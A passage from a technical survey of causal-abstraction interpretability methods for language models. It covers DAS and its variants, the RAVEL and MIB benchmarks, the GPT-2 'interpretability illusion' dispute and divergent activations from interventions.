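Sun and colleagues tested HyperDAS on Llama 3 8B with RAVEL, a benchmark that measures whether a swap changes one fact about an entity and leaves its other facts alone. HyperDAS averaged 84.7% across these two requirements, compared with 76.0% for the previous best method, a version of DAS that always swaps at the last token of the entity's name. HyperDAS needed about 2.4 times as much computation for one attribute, and researchers still had to choose the layer.

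A hypernetwork is also powerful enough to score well without isolating any concept. Given the part of the base prompt that specifies which fact is being asked about, it could swap only when that fact matched the description. Sun and colleagues therefore hid that part from it. Even so, for city names of three tokens, it usually read from the last token of the source's name but wrote to the second-to-last token of the base's. If a concept has one location, these positions should match. A version that had to treat both prompts alike averaged only 76.9%. Most of the drop came from the benchmark's verbs, while the score for cities rose slightly, so the mismatched positions were not necessary for every kind of concept.

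*PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) gives a way to choose a site without training a rotation at each one. The method starts from the idea that a variable and the site that carries it should affect the output in similar ways. It swaps each causal variable in the high-level causal model on a sample of input pairs and records how the output changes, then does the same for each candidate site in the network. This gives an "effect signature" uᵢ for each variable i and vⱼ for each site j, which can be compared because both describe changes to the same output.

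Optimal transport, a mathematical theory of moving mass at the lowest cost, then matches the two sets. Each variable has a fixed amount of mass to distribute among the sites. If Πᵢⱼ is the amount that goes from variable i to site j, the method looks for the plan that minimises

Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ ‖uᵢ − vⱼ‖²

plus a term that makes the calculation faster. Sites that receive a lot of a variable's mass are good candidates for it. When many sites are likely to be irrelevant, a variant of the method lets them receive almost nothing. The search can begin with whole layers and continue inside the best one.

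Chang and colleagues tried this on Gemma-2-2B, which had to pick the lettered option that named the right colour. The causal variables were the position of the right option and its letter. Running DAS on all 26 layers gave an average IIA of 89.6% and took 510 minutes. Using PLOT to choose layers and running DAS only on those gave 87.5% in 25 minutes. All the test pairs required the variable to change, so a swap with no effect counted as a failure. The search covered only the last token, so the experiment didn't test how to choose the token position, which is the problem HyperDAS tackles.

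On a version of the equality task from the previous section, PLOT reached 99.3% in about four seconds by swapping individual neurons, while DAS reached 99.7% in about three minutes. In one run, PLOT used six neurons for one relation and five for the other. In the original DAS study, the best group of neighbouring neurons reached only 60%, though on a different network. Rotations may have seemed more necessary than they are partly because that study tested only neighbouring neurons.

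### Algorithms that fit some of the inputs

Better searches don't help much if the proposed algorithm is only partly right. An IIA of 0.70 could mean that the algorithm is slightly wrong for every input, or that it is exactly right for some inputs and useless for others.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, found a case of this kind in GPT-2 small, which they had trained to add three numbers, X, Y and Z. DAS could find each number separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. Between those layers, partial sums such as X + Y fitted some of the swaps, but no single algorithm fitted all of them. They therefore allowed different algorithms for different inputs. Inputs that fit none of these algorithms are assigned to a trivial model whose only variable is the total, which always fits but doesn't describe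 the intermediate steps.

To divide up the inputs, they try swaps between every pair, in both directions, for each algorithm. They then build a group for each algorithm, adding the inputs with the most successful swaps first and stopping when the group's IIA would fall below a chosen threshold. They assign the largest group to its algorithm and repeat the process with the remaining inputs. On a second task with 64 logical expressions, one combination of algorithms covered 88% of the inputs with perfect IIA, while each algorithm in it covered less than half alone. With a threshold of 0.8, combining them did not help.

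The procedure selects inputs on which the swaps succeed, so high IIA within a group is expected. Predicting which group a new input belongs to would be more convincing. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) add this step in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They connect two inputs if the swaps between them work in both directions, look for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are connected, and train a classifier to recognise each group's members.

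In one test, GPT-2 small had learned to compute "(A and B) or C". DAS found a site that seemed to hold the final answer, but its IIA was only 0.78. "A and B" was false for nearly all the inputs in the main group, so the answer for those inputs was equal to C. The site evidently tracked C rather than the full answer. Li and colleagues added "A and B" to the causal model as a variable, repeated the procedure, and recovered the whole algorithm.

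They also examined how Gemma-2-2B answers questions about a list of ten people, such as who filled a cup. They hypothesized that the model stores the relevant person's position in the list. This hypothesis worked well for the first three people and the last, but poorly for those in the middle. A classifier that used sparse autoencoder features could pick out new inputs on which the hypothesis had an IIA of 98%.

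A subspace can score high within a group even if it doesn't represent the concept. In Llama 3.1 8B, a subspace that was supposed to hold a city's language had an overall IIA of 14.3%, but about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should change nothing, so a useless subspace would also score high. Li and colleagues conclude that this subspace doesn't represent language in general.

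When IIA is mediocre, these methods can help identify what the hypothesis is missing. A person still has to define the task and propose a starting point, and Li and colleagues mostly tested hypotheses with a single variable.

### Why a model picks the wrong pronoun

Suppose a text refers to a technician as "they" and then to a customer as "she". If a language model must next choose a pronoun for the technician, the correct choice is "they". Choosing "she" would suggest that the model repeats the latest pronoun, and choosing "he" would suggest that it relies on a stereotype about technicians. Adding one sentence about a second person cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 83.2% to 51.2%.

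Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, expressed the possible explanations as three causal models. In group binding, the model stores the occupation and its stated pronoun as a unit and retrieves the pronoun later. In recency, the latest pronoun determines the answer, and in stereotype, the occupation alone does. They built three sets of 14,400 examples, each designed to separate one mechanism from the other two, and ran Boundless DAS on six models. The table shows each mechanism's IIA on the set built for it.

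| Model | Group binding | Recency | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| OLMo 1B | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| OLMo 13B | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 9B | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

No mechanism scores best in every model, and most of the scores are far from perfect. The stereotype scores are especially hard to interpret because, without context, Qwen 7B's preferred pronoun was "he" for almost every occupation in the data. A subspace that merely pushed the model towards "he" would therefore score very well on this test, whether or not it represented anything about occupations.

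Trinley and colleagues next applied each learned rotation to the sets designed for the other mechanisms. The recency rotation behaved differently from the others. In Gemma 9B, it scored 0.99 on its own set and 0.00 on the stereotype set. The rotations for group binding and stereotype tended to succeed and fail together, so they probably describe overlapping subspaces.

A weighted combination of the three mechanisms matched the models' pronoun probabilities with a similarity of 0.915 to 0.995, where 1 is a perfect match. Trinley and colleagues describe this as explaining 91–99.5% of behaviour, which is too generous. Group binding alone scored between 0.70 and 0.98. The combination also uses probabilities obtained by swapping whole activation vectors, so the match doesn't test the learned subspaces. Leaving out group binding made little difference in most models and improved the match in OLMo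 13B, which suggests that the models rely mainly on recency and stereotype.

The clearest evidence of competition came from a separate experiment on attention heads, the components that move information between token positions. Trinley and colleagues looked for heads that copy the latest pronoun and switched them off. In Qwen 7B, disabling a single head raised accuracy from 46% to 90% on 50 test examples. The model still contained the information about the technician's pronoun when it answered wrongly, but the copying head had been overriding it.

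## Names in GPT-2: the dispute over illusory subspaces

A swap can produce the predicted output for the wrong reason. This is easiest to catch on a task where researchers already know how the network works, as they do for one task in GPT-2 small. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, ran DAS on this task and found two subspaces that seemed to carry the same variable. One matched the known mechanism. The other lay in a component that contributes almost nothing to the task, yet swapping it still pushed the model towards the predicted answer. They called this an interpretability illusion. The inventors of DAS, with two colleagues, replied the next year that it was simply a fact about how networks represent things.

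### A task with a known circuit

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" should continue with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, since Mary is the indirect object. GPT-2 small completes such sentences correctly about 91% of the time, and it gives the correct name a higher probability than the other name in about 99% of cases.

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), Wang, Variengien and colleagues identified the components responsible, mostly by intervening on whole components. In their account, the model finds the two names, detects which one is repeated, and predicts the other. Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0 to 11) write a signal into the residual stream at the last token. The main part of this signal encodes whether the repeated name came first or second, and it directs later attention away from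 the name in that position. In layers 9 to 11, heads called name movers use the signal to attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

This signal is a good target for DAS because it has only two values, which could fit on a single line. The source input can be the same sentence with the first two names swapped, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave an apple to". Copying the signal from the source run into the original run should make the name movers avoid the first name, Mary, and output "John".

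The MLP of layer 8 sits between the heads that write the signal and the heads that use it. An MLP is the part of a transformer layer that processes each token position separately. In GPT-2 small, it expands a vector of 768 entries to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a matrix W_out. This produces a vector of 768 entries, which the layer adds to the residual stream. Because W_out reduces 3,072 dimensions to 768, it maps a subspace of at least 2,304 dimensions to zero. This subspace is its null space, and changing an activation along it has no effect on anything later in the network. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this MLP.

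### Switching on an inactive direction

A swap along a direction v can change the output only if the base and source have different values along v and moving along v affects the rest of the computation. A direction that represents the concept meets both conditions, but so can a mixture of two directions, one that meets only the first condition and one that meets only the second.

Suppose the horizontal axis of a plane separates the inputs but lies in the null space, so moving along it doesn't affect the output. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction disconnected. Moving along the vertical axis could change the output, but every natural input has the value 0 along it, so they call it dormant. If the source activation is (1, 0) and the base is (−1, 0), replacing the base's horizontal value with the source's changes the activation but not the output. Replacing the vertical value changes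 neither, because both values are 0.

Now swap along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2. The source has the value 1/√2 along v and the base has −1/√2, a difference of √2. The swap adds this difference, multiplied by v, to the base:

h' = (−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The swap has changed the vertical value from 0 to 1, activating the dormant direction. Exchanging base and source gives (0, −1) instead, so the effect on the output depends on the source, as it would for a real variable.

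Other angles also work, but less well. Let v = (cos θ, sin θ), and let the source and base differ by D along the disconnected direction. Their values along v then differ by D cos θ. The swap moves the base that far along v, and a fraction sin θ of the movement is vertical. The dormant direction therefore changes by

D cos θ sin θ = (D/2) sin 2θ

A swap of this kind can move at most half of the difference D into the dormant direction, which happens at 45°. At 20° it moves about 0.32D. Later weights can make up for the loss.

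A three-neuron network by Makelov and colleagues shows this compensation. On input x, its hidden vector is (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The neuron h₁ is disconnected from the output, h₂ is dormant, and h₃ carries the input to the output. With x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, swapping h₃ gives the output 5, as it should. Swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves h₃ unchanged but turns the hidden vector (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1). The output is again 2 · 2 + 1 = 5, so the two swaps can't be told apart by their outputs.

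### Two subspaces for one signal

Makelov and colleagues trained DAS to find one direction in the layer-8 MLP and another in the residual stream just after layer 8. They tested both on names, places and sentence templates they had not used in training. They mainly measured how much of the gap between the model's scores (logits) for the two names a swap removed. A swap that removes 0% of the gap has no effect, while one that removes more than 100% makes the model prefer the other name on average. They also counted how often the other name became the model's prediction, which is the IIA for these pairs.

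| Swapped part | Share of gap removed | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without the part name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the original answer, but swapping one direction inside it removed almost half the gap. Most of that effect disappeared without the direction's null-space part, which has no effect on its own. The null-space part also separated the two name orders much better than the rest of the direction. The lengths of the two parts were about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture that the 45° result predicts.

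In the residual stream, removing the part that the name movers do not use made little difference. Every direction there affects at least one later component, so Makelov and colleagues approximated this comparison using the 192 dimensions from which three name movers compute their attention.

They also gave evidence that did not depend on the swap's effect on the output. They computed the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other. Its cosine similarity to the DAS direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Only the attention heads known to send the position signal wrote different values along the DAS direction for the two name orders. Swapping in the residual stream also makes the result more credible, because everything that earlier layers contribute at the last token passes through that stream. No earlier component can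 send the signal around the swap, as it easily could if the swap were in an MLP.

Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones of a similar scale. DAS trained on the random MLP's activations found a direction that reduced the gap even more than the original one. The subspace therefore seems to depend on where the MLP is in the network rather than on anything it has learned. Using 100 dimensions instead of one didn't remove the illusion either. Swapping the 100-dimensional subspace closed 62% of the gap, but only 17% after they separated the null-space parts from the others.

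They expect such subspaces to be common. Suppose two components communicate through the residual stream and an MLP sits between them. The MLP's input contains the signal, and the two classes usually remain separable after its nonlinear step, even along a direction in the null space of W_out. Since W_out can write in any direction of the residual stream, another direction in the MLP's activations can reproduce the signal. Combining these two directions gives a swap that works, whether or not the MLP has any role in the task.

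The results could also mean that the MLP contains two subspaces that both carry the position signal but have opposite effects, which cancel out when the whole MLP is swapped. Swapping only one subspace would stop the effects from cancelling. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out for a particular MLP, but they find it implausible that nearly every MLP between two communicating components would contain such a pair.

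### Changing a fact where it isn't stored

The second experiment used GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, and 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. For each pair, DAS learned one direction in an MLP along which swapping activations would make the model give the second answer to the first prompt. The swaps often succeeded, but they stopped working without the direction's null-space part. Swapping the whole MLP activation had little effect.

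These swaps are closely related to a method for editing facts called ROME, which changes a model's weights permanently. ROME replaces W_out with W_out + abᵀ, where a and b are vectors. Because abᵀ has rank one, it can only add multiples of a to the MLP's output. For an activation h, it adds (b · h)a. A swap along v adds

(v · (h_source − h_base)) W_out v

These are equal on the base input if a is the whole expression above and b · h_base = 1. Every one-dimensional swap in an MLP therefore has a rank-one edit with the same effect at that token. Conversely, Makelov and colleagues approximated ROME's edits with an intervention on a single direction. The match was close in layers 20 to 35, and the intervention depended almost entirely on its null-space part.

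This helps explain why ROME can change a fact by editing a layer that doesn't seem to store it, as Hase and colleagues (2023) found. The edit can open a new path through the layer. That is fine for changing the model's answer, but it makes a successful edit poor evidence of where the fact was stored.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to both the definition and the experiments. They began with the three-neuron network, where h₃, the direction Makelov and colleagues consider faithful, also has a null-space part. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Using this shorter vector in the swap formula changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5. Since 80% of the effect is gone, h₃ would fail the test.

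But swapping along a direction requires a vector of length one, and the code for the original experiments rescales the remaining part to that length. After rescaling, the output is 5, so h₃ passes. Wu and colleagues mention the rescaling in a footnote but mistakenly say that it would make the apparent illusion larger. The supposedly illusory direction also passes, because a network with one output has only one direction orthogonal to its null space, and both candidates become that direction once their null-space parts are removed and the rest is rescaled. So the example shows that the test can miss illusory directions, not that it rejects faithful ones.

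The general argument is stronger than the example. Natural activations vary in many directions, and this variation need not be perpendicular to the null space of the next weight matrix. A faithful representation can therefore have a component in that null space, so finding such a component isn't enough to show that a subspace is illusory.

Wu and colleagues also point out that the three-neuron network has more than one valid description. In rotated coordinates, its output is x − x + x. The "illusory" direction carries the first x, the direction (−1, 1, 0)/√2 carries the −x that cancels it, and h₃ carries the last x. Swapping either positive copy gives the source's answer. Makelov and colleagues concede this in an appendix, but answer that in GPT-2 a similar change of coordinates would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream, two components they regard as meaningful units.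 This part of the dispute is about what counts as an explanation. The whole-MLP swap is the more relevant evidence about what the MLP contributes on ordinary inputs, and it supports Makelov and colleagues. The MLP subspace is still a genuine finding about which directions could control the output.

The strongest objection to the experiments concerns the 4.2% IIA. Wu and colleagues would treat such a score as a failure to find the variable, given that the model solves the task more than 90% of the time. They add that the score gap can be misleading. A swap that lowers the probability of a name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half the gap but hardly changes the model's behaviour. In this experiment, though, the average gap was about 3.5, which makes the correct name about 33 times as likely as the other. Removing 46.7% of that gap would bring the ratio down to roughly 6, which is a large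 effect for one component in a circuit that spreads its work over several. Even so, anyone who judged the MLP subspace by IIA would have rejected it, so this experiment doesn't show that a high IIA can be illusory.

The factual-recall swaps often succeeded, but Wu and colleagues object that DAS learned each direction from a single pair of facts and was scored on that same pair. A direction learned this way only has to produce one particular answer. The objection is sound, so the result can't be treated as a failed search for a general variable such as "the city where a landmark is". The objection doesn't affect the algebra that connects swaps to rank-one edits.

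They also criticise the use of plots that show how well each part of a direction separates the inputs. Such plots, like a probe's accuracy, give only correlational evidence, but the main evidence came from swaps.

When Wu and colleagues ran DAS on the names task, they got similar results, with about 70% IIA in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. The attention output of layer 8 reached about 48%, but none of its heads scored above 0% alone. Both groups therefore agree about where the position signal is. Makelov and colleagues had recommended using DAS in the residual stream and checking its results with other kinds of evidence, and nothing in the reply undermines that advice.

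*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) has since described the illusion as a special case of a wider problem, in which a swap joins two causally unrelated directions that need not involve the null space.

### Activations outside the natural range

In the two-dimensional example, the swap produced (0, 1), although every natural activation had 0 as its second entry. Potts, who co-wrote the reply, later worked with Grant, Han and colleagues to study more generally when such unnatural activations matter (*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, 2025). They call an activation divergent if it falls outside the range that natural inputs produce.

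Even swapping one neuron can cause divergence from the natural activations. Suppose these fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the axes avoid this problem for every coordinate swap.

They then tested three methods on language models: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and running Boundless DAS on the price task from the previous section. They compared natural and altered activations using earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. This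 shows that divergence is common, but it doesn't show that the conclusions drawn from these methods are wrong.

Divergence is harmless to many claims if it lies in the null space of everything that follows. It can also be harmless if later layers use only the sign of a value and the swap changes only its size. It is harmful, or "pernicious", when it activates a pathway that natural inputs never use. Grant and colleagues give a small example with three hidden units and two classes, A and B. The network answers A if any unit is active. Natural A inputs activate the first or second unit, and natural B inputs activate none. Adding the average difference between A and B to one of the B activations switches on only the third unit, which no natural input activates. The answer changes to A as expected, but the experiment does not show how the network normally recognises A.

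A hidden pathway can also have no visible effect until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a context value and a third class, C. The same intervention then gives A in some contexts and C in others, even though no natural input would give C in those contexts. Testing every context is usually impossible. Whether a divergence is harmful also depends on the claim being made. A direction that controls the output through an unnatural pathway may be fine for steering a model but misleading as an account of its normal computation.

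Their proposed remedy, the counterfactual latent loss, gives DAS an extra target. After a swap, the causal model specifies which values the activation should now represent. The method collects natural activations with those values, averages them, and penalises the distance between this average and the swapped activation. The total loss is

L = ε · L_CL + L_DAS

where L_DAS is the usual loss on the network's output, L_CL is the new penalty, and ε sets its weight. On the price task, small values of ε reduced divergence without lowering IIA. On synthetic data, Grant and colleagues applied a version of the penalty only to the subspaces that carry causal variables, and used it instead of the usual loss. The earth mover's distance along the two causal dimensions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA stayed above 99%. The learned alignments also transferred better to classes that had not been part of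 the training.

The penalty reduces all divergence, including the harmless kind, and a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden pathway. It also relies on the causal model under test to choose the target activations. Grant and colleagues leave open how to tell harmful from harmless divergence in general.

As a precaution, researchers often check that altered activations stay close to natural ones. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), for example, altered activations in Google's Gemma 3 kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals, within the normal variation between inputs. This check helps rule out general disruption of the model, but it may not reveal a wrong mechanism.

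Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested such checks by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the models behaved as before. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to find which successful interventions had depended on them. When the models had to choose between "he" and "she", two common distance measures were worse than chance at identifying these interventions, because the misleading ones tended to be closer to natural activations than the others.

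In the same task, when the planted pathways involved individual units leaving their natural range, between 81% and 100% of DAS's successes depended mostly on those pathways. DAS optimises only the output, so nothing in its objective favours the normal mechanism over a shortcut. Liu and Chen looked for such shortcuts in unmodified models by forcing later units back into their natural ranges and measuring how much of the effect disappeared. In GPT-2 and two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions seemed to depend on unnatural activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for singular and plural verbs, but only when they barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the real variable. Their detector is unreliable when each unit stays within its natural range and only the combination is unusual, so the low rates in GPT-2 and Pythia don't rule out shortcuts of that kind.

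## Facts about cities: supervised subspaces against feature dictionaries

The swaps on GPT-2's names tested whether a subspace could change an answer. A swap can pass that test while also changing other answers that should stay the same. If researchers copy everything a model represents about Tokyo into a sentence about Paris, the model will place Paris in Asia, but it will also answer that people in Paris speak Japanese. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that tests isolation as well as control. To do well, a method must find a part of the activation vector that changes a city's continent without changing its country or language.

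### Changing the continent and nothing else

In a typical test, the base input is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source input is "Tokyo is a large city". Researchers copy a candidate subspace from the last token of "Tokyo" to the last token of "Paris". If the subspace encodes the continent, the answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". They then make the same swap in "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French".

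The Cause score is the share of swaps that produce the source city's value when the prompt asks about the chosen attribute. The Iso score is the share that leave the answer unchanged when the prompt asks about a different attribute. The final score is their average:

Disentangle = ½ (Cause + Iso)

A subspace that held everything about the city could get 100% for Cause and 0% for Iso, while an empty subspace would get 0% and 100%. Each averages 50%, so a method has to both control the attribute and isolate it to score well.

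RAVEL includes 3,552 cities with six attributes each: country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. It also covers four other kinds of entity, such as Nobel laureates and verbs. One version of the test uses entities that were not in the method's training data, and another uses new prompts.

A perfect score may be impossible. A city's country determines its continent, so a model could store only the country and work out the continent when a prompt requires it. No swap at the city's name could then change the country and keep the old continent. A low score can therefore reflect how the model stores these facts rather than a weakness in the method.

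### Training for isolation

Ordinary DAS learns only from prompts where the answer should change, so nothing discourages it from including directions that carry other facts. In Llama 2 7B, swapping the continent subspace that DAS found also changed the time zone 62% of the time. Huang and colleagues introduced multi-task DAS to correct this. Its loss for an attribute A is

L = L_Cause(A) + the average of L_Iso(A*) over all other attributes A*

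Both terms come from swapping the same subspace. In L_Cause, the label is the source city's value of A. In L_Iso, the prompt asks about A*, and the label is the base city's value of A*. A direction that carries both continent and language lowers L_Cause but raises L_Iso.

On unseen entities, multi-task DAS scored 60.1% and ordinary DAS 56.5%. On new prompts, they scored 65.6% and 57.3%. An SAE scored 48.6% and 46.8% respectively on the two tests, slightly worse than not intervening on the model. But this was a weak test of feature dictionaries, because Huang and colleagues trained a fairly small SAE, with 16,384 entries, and chose its entries with a linear classifier that predicted the attribute. The classifier could pick entries that correlated with a city's continent but had no effect on the model's answer.

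All five supervised methods had trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude, despite their different training objectives. This suggests that the difficulty lies at least partly in the model.

### A common test for different features

A fairer comparison would select every kind of feature in the same way. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), does this for RAVEL's city questions and four other tasks: the names task from GPT-2, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. It tests GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, though not every model is tested on every task. MIB has public data for training and testing, as well as private test sets. Researchers can get a score on the private sets only by uploading their method's features to a server, which makes it harder to tune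 a method to the test.

DAS learns a new subspace for each causal variable. The other methods start with a fixed set of features and learn a mask that selects some of them. The mask gives feature i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and the swap becomes

fᵢ' = (1 − wᵢ) fᵢ(base) + wᵢ fᵢ(source)

Training adjusts the weights to produce the answers that the causal model predicts, and a penalty keeps most of the weights near zero. After training, each feature comes from either the base or the source. This resembles the boundary mask in Boundless DAS, but here the axes stay fixed and each has its own weight.

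Mueller and colleagues applied the mask to neurons, principal components and the features of large public SAEs. Principal components are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. For SAE features, the decoder turns the altered feature values back into an activation vector. As a baseline, they also swapped the full activation vector.

The multiple-choice task, like the one used to test PLOT, asks for the lettered option that names the right colour. The proposed algorithm first finds that option's position, then looks up its letter. Suppose the base input has options A, B, C and D, with the second correct, and the source input has W, X, Y and Z, with the fourth correct. Replacing the base's position, which MIB calls the answer order, with the source's should give "D", the fourth letter in the base. Replacing the answer letter instead should give "Z", so the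 test can tell the two variables apart.

The table shows IIA in Gemma-2 for two variables. The first number is the mean over all layers, and the number in brackets is for the best layer.

| What the swap uses | Continent | Answer order |
|---|---|---|
| DAS subspace | 75 (85) | 77 (93) |
| Masked neurons | 66 (71) | 63 (84) |
| Masked principal components | 63 (70) | 52 (81) |
| Masked SAE features | 64 (72) | 51 (65) |
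| Full vector | 48 (62) | 44 (77) |

### What the differences mean

Swapping the full vector does badly on the continent because the vector also carries the city's other attributes. Even its best score, 62%, probably doesn't reflect any success. Half the prompts in MIB ask about an attribute that should not change, so a swap with no effect gets all of those right. It also gets the other prompts right when the two cities share a continent.

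*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) reports layer-by-layer scores that suggest how much a swap with no effect would score. In each of the last eight layers of Llama-3.1, masked SAE features score between 62.4% and 62.6% on the continent, as expected if their swaps had no effect. If the baseline is similar in Gemma-2, the SAE's best score is about 10 points above it and DAS's is about 23.

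Comparing neurons with SAE features tests the dictionary most directly, because the two methods use the same labels and the same kind of mask and differ only in their features. For the continent, the SAE has no clear advantage. For answer order, it scores 12 points below neurons on average and 19 below at the best layer, where it also scores below the full vector. One possible reason is that an SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, and the mask can't select anything the reconstruction leaves out.

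DAS scores 9 to 14 points higher than masked neurons in the table, which suggests that directions spread across neurons capture these variables better than whole neurons do. But for the answer letter in the multiple-choice task, the best-layer scores in Gemma-2 are 97% for DAS, 99% for masked neurons and 100% for the full vector. In late layers, the vector at the last token presumably contains little that affects the output except the answer, so isolating part of it doesn't help.

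The means in the table also include layers where the variable may be absent from the tested positions. Shafran and colleagues report that the score of masked neurons on answer order jumps from 53.5% at layer 16 of Gemma-2 to 82.1% at layer 17. The best-layer score is therefore a better measure of whether a method can find the variable, although picking the best of 26 layers favours lucky results. Luck is a particular concern in the multiple-choice task, which has about 100 training questions and only 50 in each test set.

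### Newer scores on the same tasks

In late 2025, BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting neural networks, ran a competition based on MIB. Only one team entered the contest for causal variables, as Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. The team submitted two extensions of DAS. One passes the features through a small neural network during training, and the simpler one uses only tanh, a function that maps each value to between −1 and 1.

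For the continent in Llama-3.1, mean IIA rose from 75% with standard DAS to 84% with tanh and 83% with the small network. At the best layer, both reached 89%, compared with 83% for standard DAS. The gains for country and language were of similar size. On answer order in the same model, the small network raised the mean only from 77% to 81%.

Arad and colleagues, who organised the competition, warn that a very flexible map can seem to find a variable the model doesn't have, because the map learns to compute the variable itself. They call for more controls before anyone treats the higher scores as better explanations. The tanh version did about as well on the city questions, so the extra network was probably not the main source of the gain there. But no one has yet run those controls on either version.

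Papers from 2026 tried MIB's tasks with other kinds of features. Shafran and colleagues used a mixture of factor analysers, which divides activation space into regions and describes each one with a centre and a few directions of variation. It models an activation in region k as

h = μₖ + Wₖz + noise

where μₖ is the region's centre, the columns of Wₖ are its directions, and z gives the amount of each. The model learns all of this without labels, and a mask then selects the useful parts. On the continent in Gemma-2, this method scored 85.7%, compared with 84.2% for DAS and 71.7% for SAE features. On answer order, it reached 80.2%, well below DAS's 92.0%.

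The result on the continent needs some caution, because Shafran and colleagues reported their best settings on validation data and trained the features on activations from the city prompts, whereas the SAEs are general-purpose. Task-specific training can't be the whole explanation, though, since MIB also computed its principal components from task data, and those scored only 70%. The division into regions didn't matter for cities, where a version with a single region did equally well, but that version fell to 35% on answer order.

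Reducing defects in SAE features doesn't necessarily improve isolation. *C²R* (2026) changes SAE training so that fewer concepts split across several features and fewer general features fail to activate because a more specific one activates instead. Both problems became less common, but the RAVEL score stayed about the same as the standard SAE's.

### Finding a variable someone has already named

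DAS has an advantage besides its choice of geometry, because it learns its directions from the answers that the causal model predicts. An SAE learns its features from unlabelled activations, and the labels only help to choose among them afterwards. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge this difference, saying it is unsurprising that DAS does best, and they use its scores as a high mark against which to compare unsupervised features.

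Part of DAS's lead also comes from its larger search space. Any set of neurons or principal components spans a subspace, so DAS can in principle find every solution that a mask over them can find. It can still do worse than a mask if its subspace has too few dimensions or if gradient descent doesn't find a good solution.

Unequal supervision can't explain all of the SAE's shortfall. Masked neurons had the same help from labels as the SAE and did as well or better in the table. Like the SAE, the factor analysers learned their features without labels, yet they matched DAS on the continent variable. So unsupervised features can do well on a known variable, at least when they are learned from data close to the task.

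A method can also work without correct answers if someone names the variable. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026), the researcher supplies only a list of possible answers and a rule for what a swap should do. The targets come from the model's own probabilities. Suppose the model gives 0.70 to the second letter in a multiple-choice question and 0.05 to each of the other three. The total is 0.85, so the second position's share is 0.70/0.85, or about 0.82. Swapping the answer order into another question should give the second position the same share there, even if its letter is different.

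With the same amount of data and training, this method did about as well as supervised alignment on MIB. On science questions, it tracked the model's own answers, including wrong ones, better than a subspace trained on the correct answers. But the researcher still has to know which variable to look for and what values it can take.

Every MIB score therefore measures how well a method recovers a variable that someone has already specified. The scores don't reflect an SAE's ability to list "continent" among thousands of other features before anyone has looked for it. DAS can't do this because it needs a specified variable to start.

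Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make this the main argument for dictionaries. In the tasks where SAEs do poorly, such as detecting whether a text mentions dogs, the researcher supplies the concept. In the tasks where they do well, the researcher is looking for the concept, such as what makes a news headline attract readers or what a model represents while it writes a poem. Peng and colleagues add that people can explain SAE features much more faithfully than neurons. MIB doesn't measure how faithfully features can be explained. If an SAE feature and a set of neurons control the continent equally well, the feature is still more useful to someone who doesn't yet know that continents matter.

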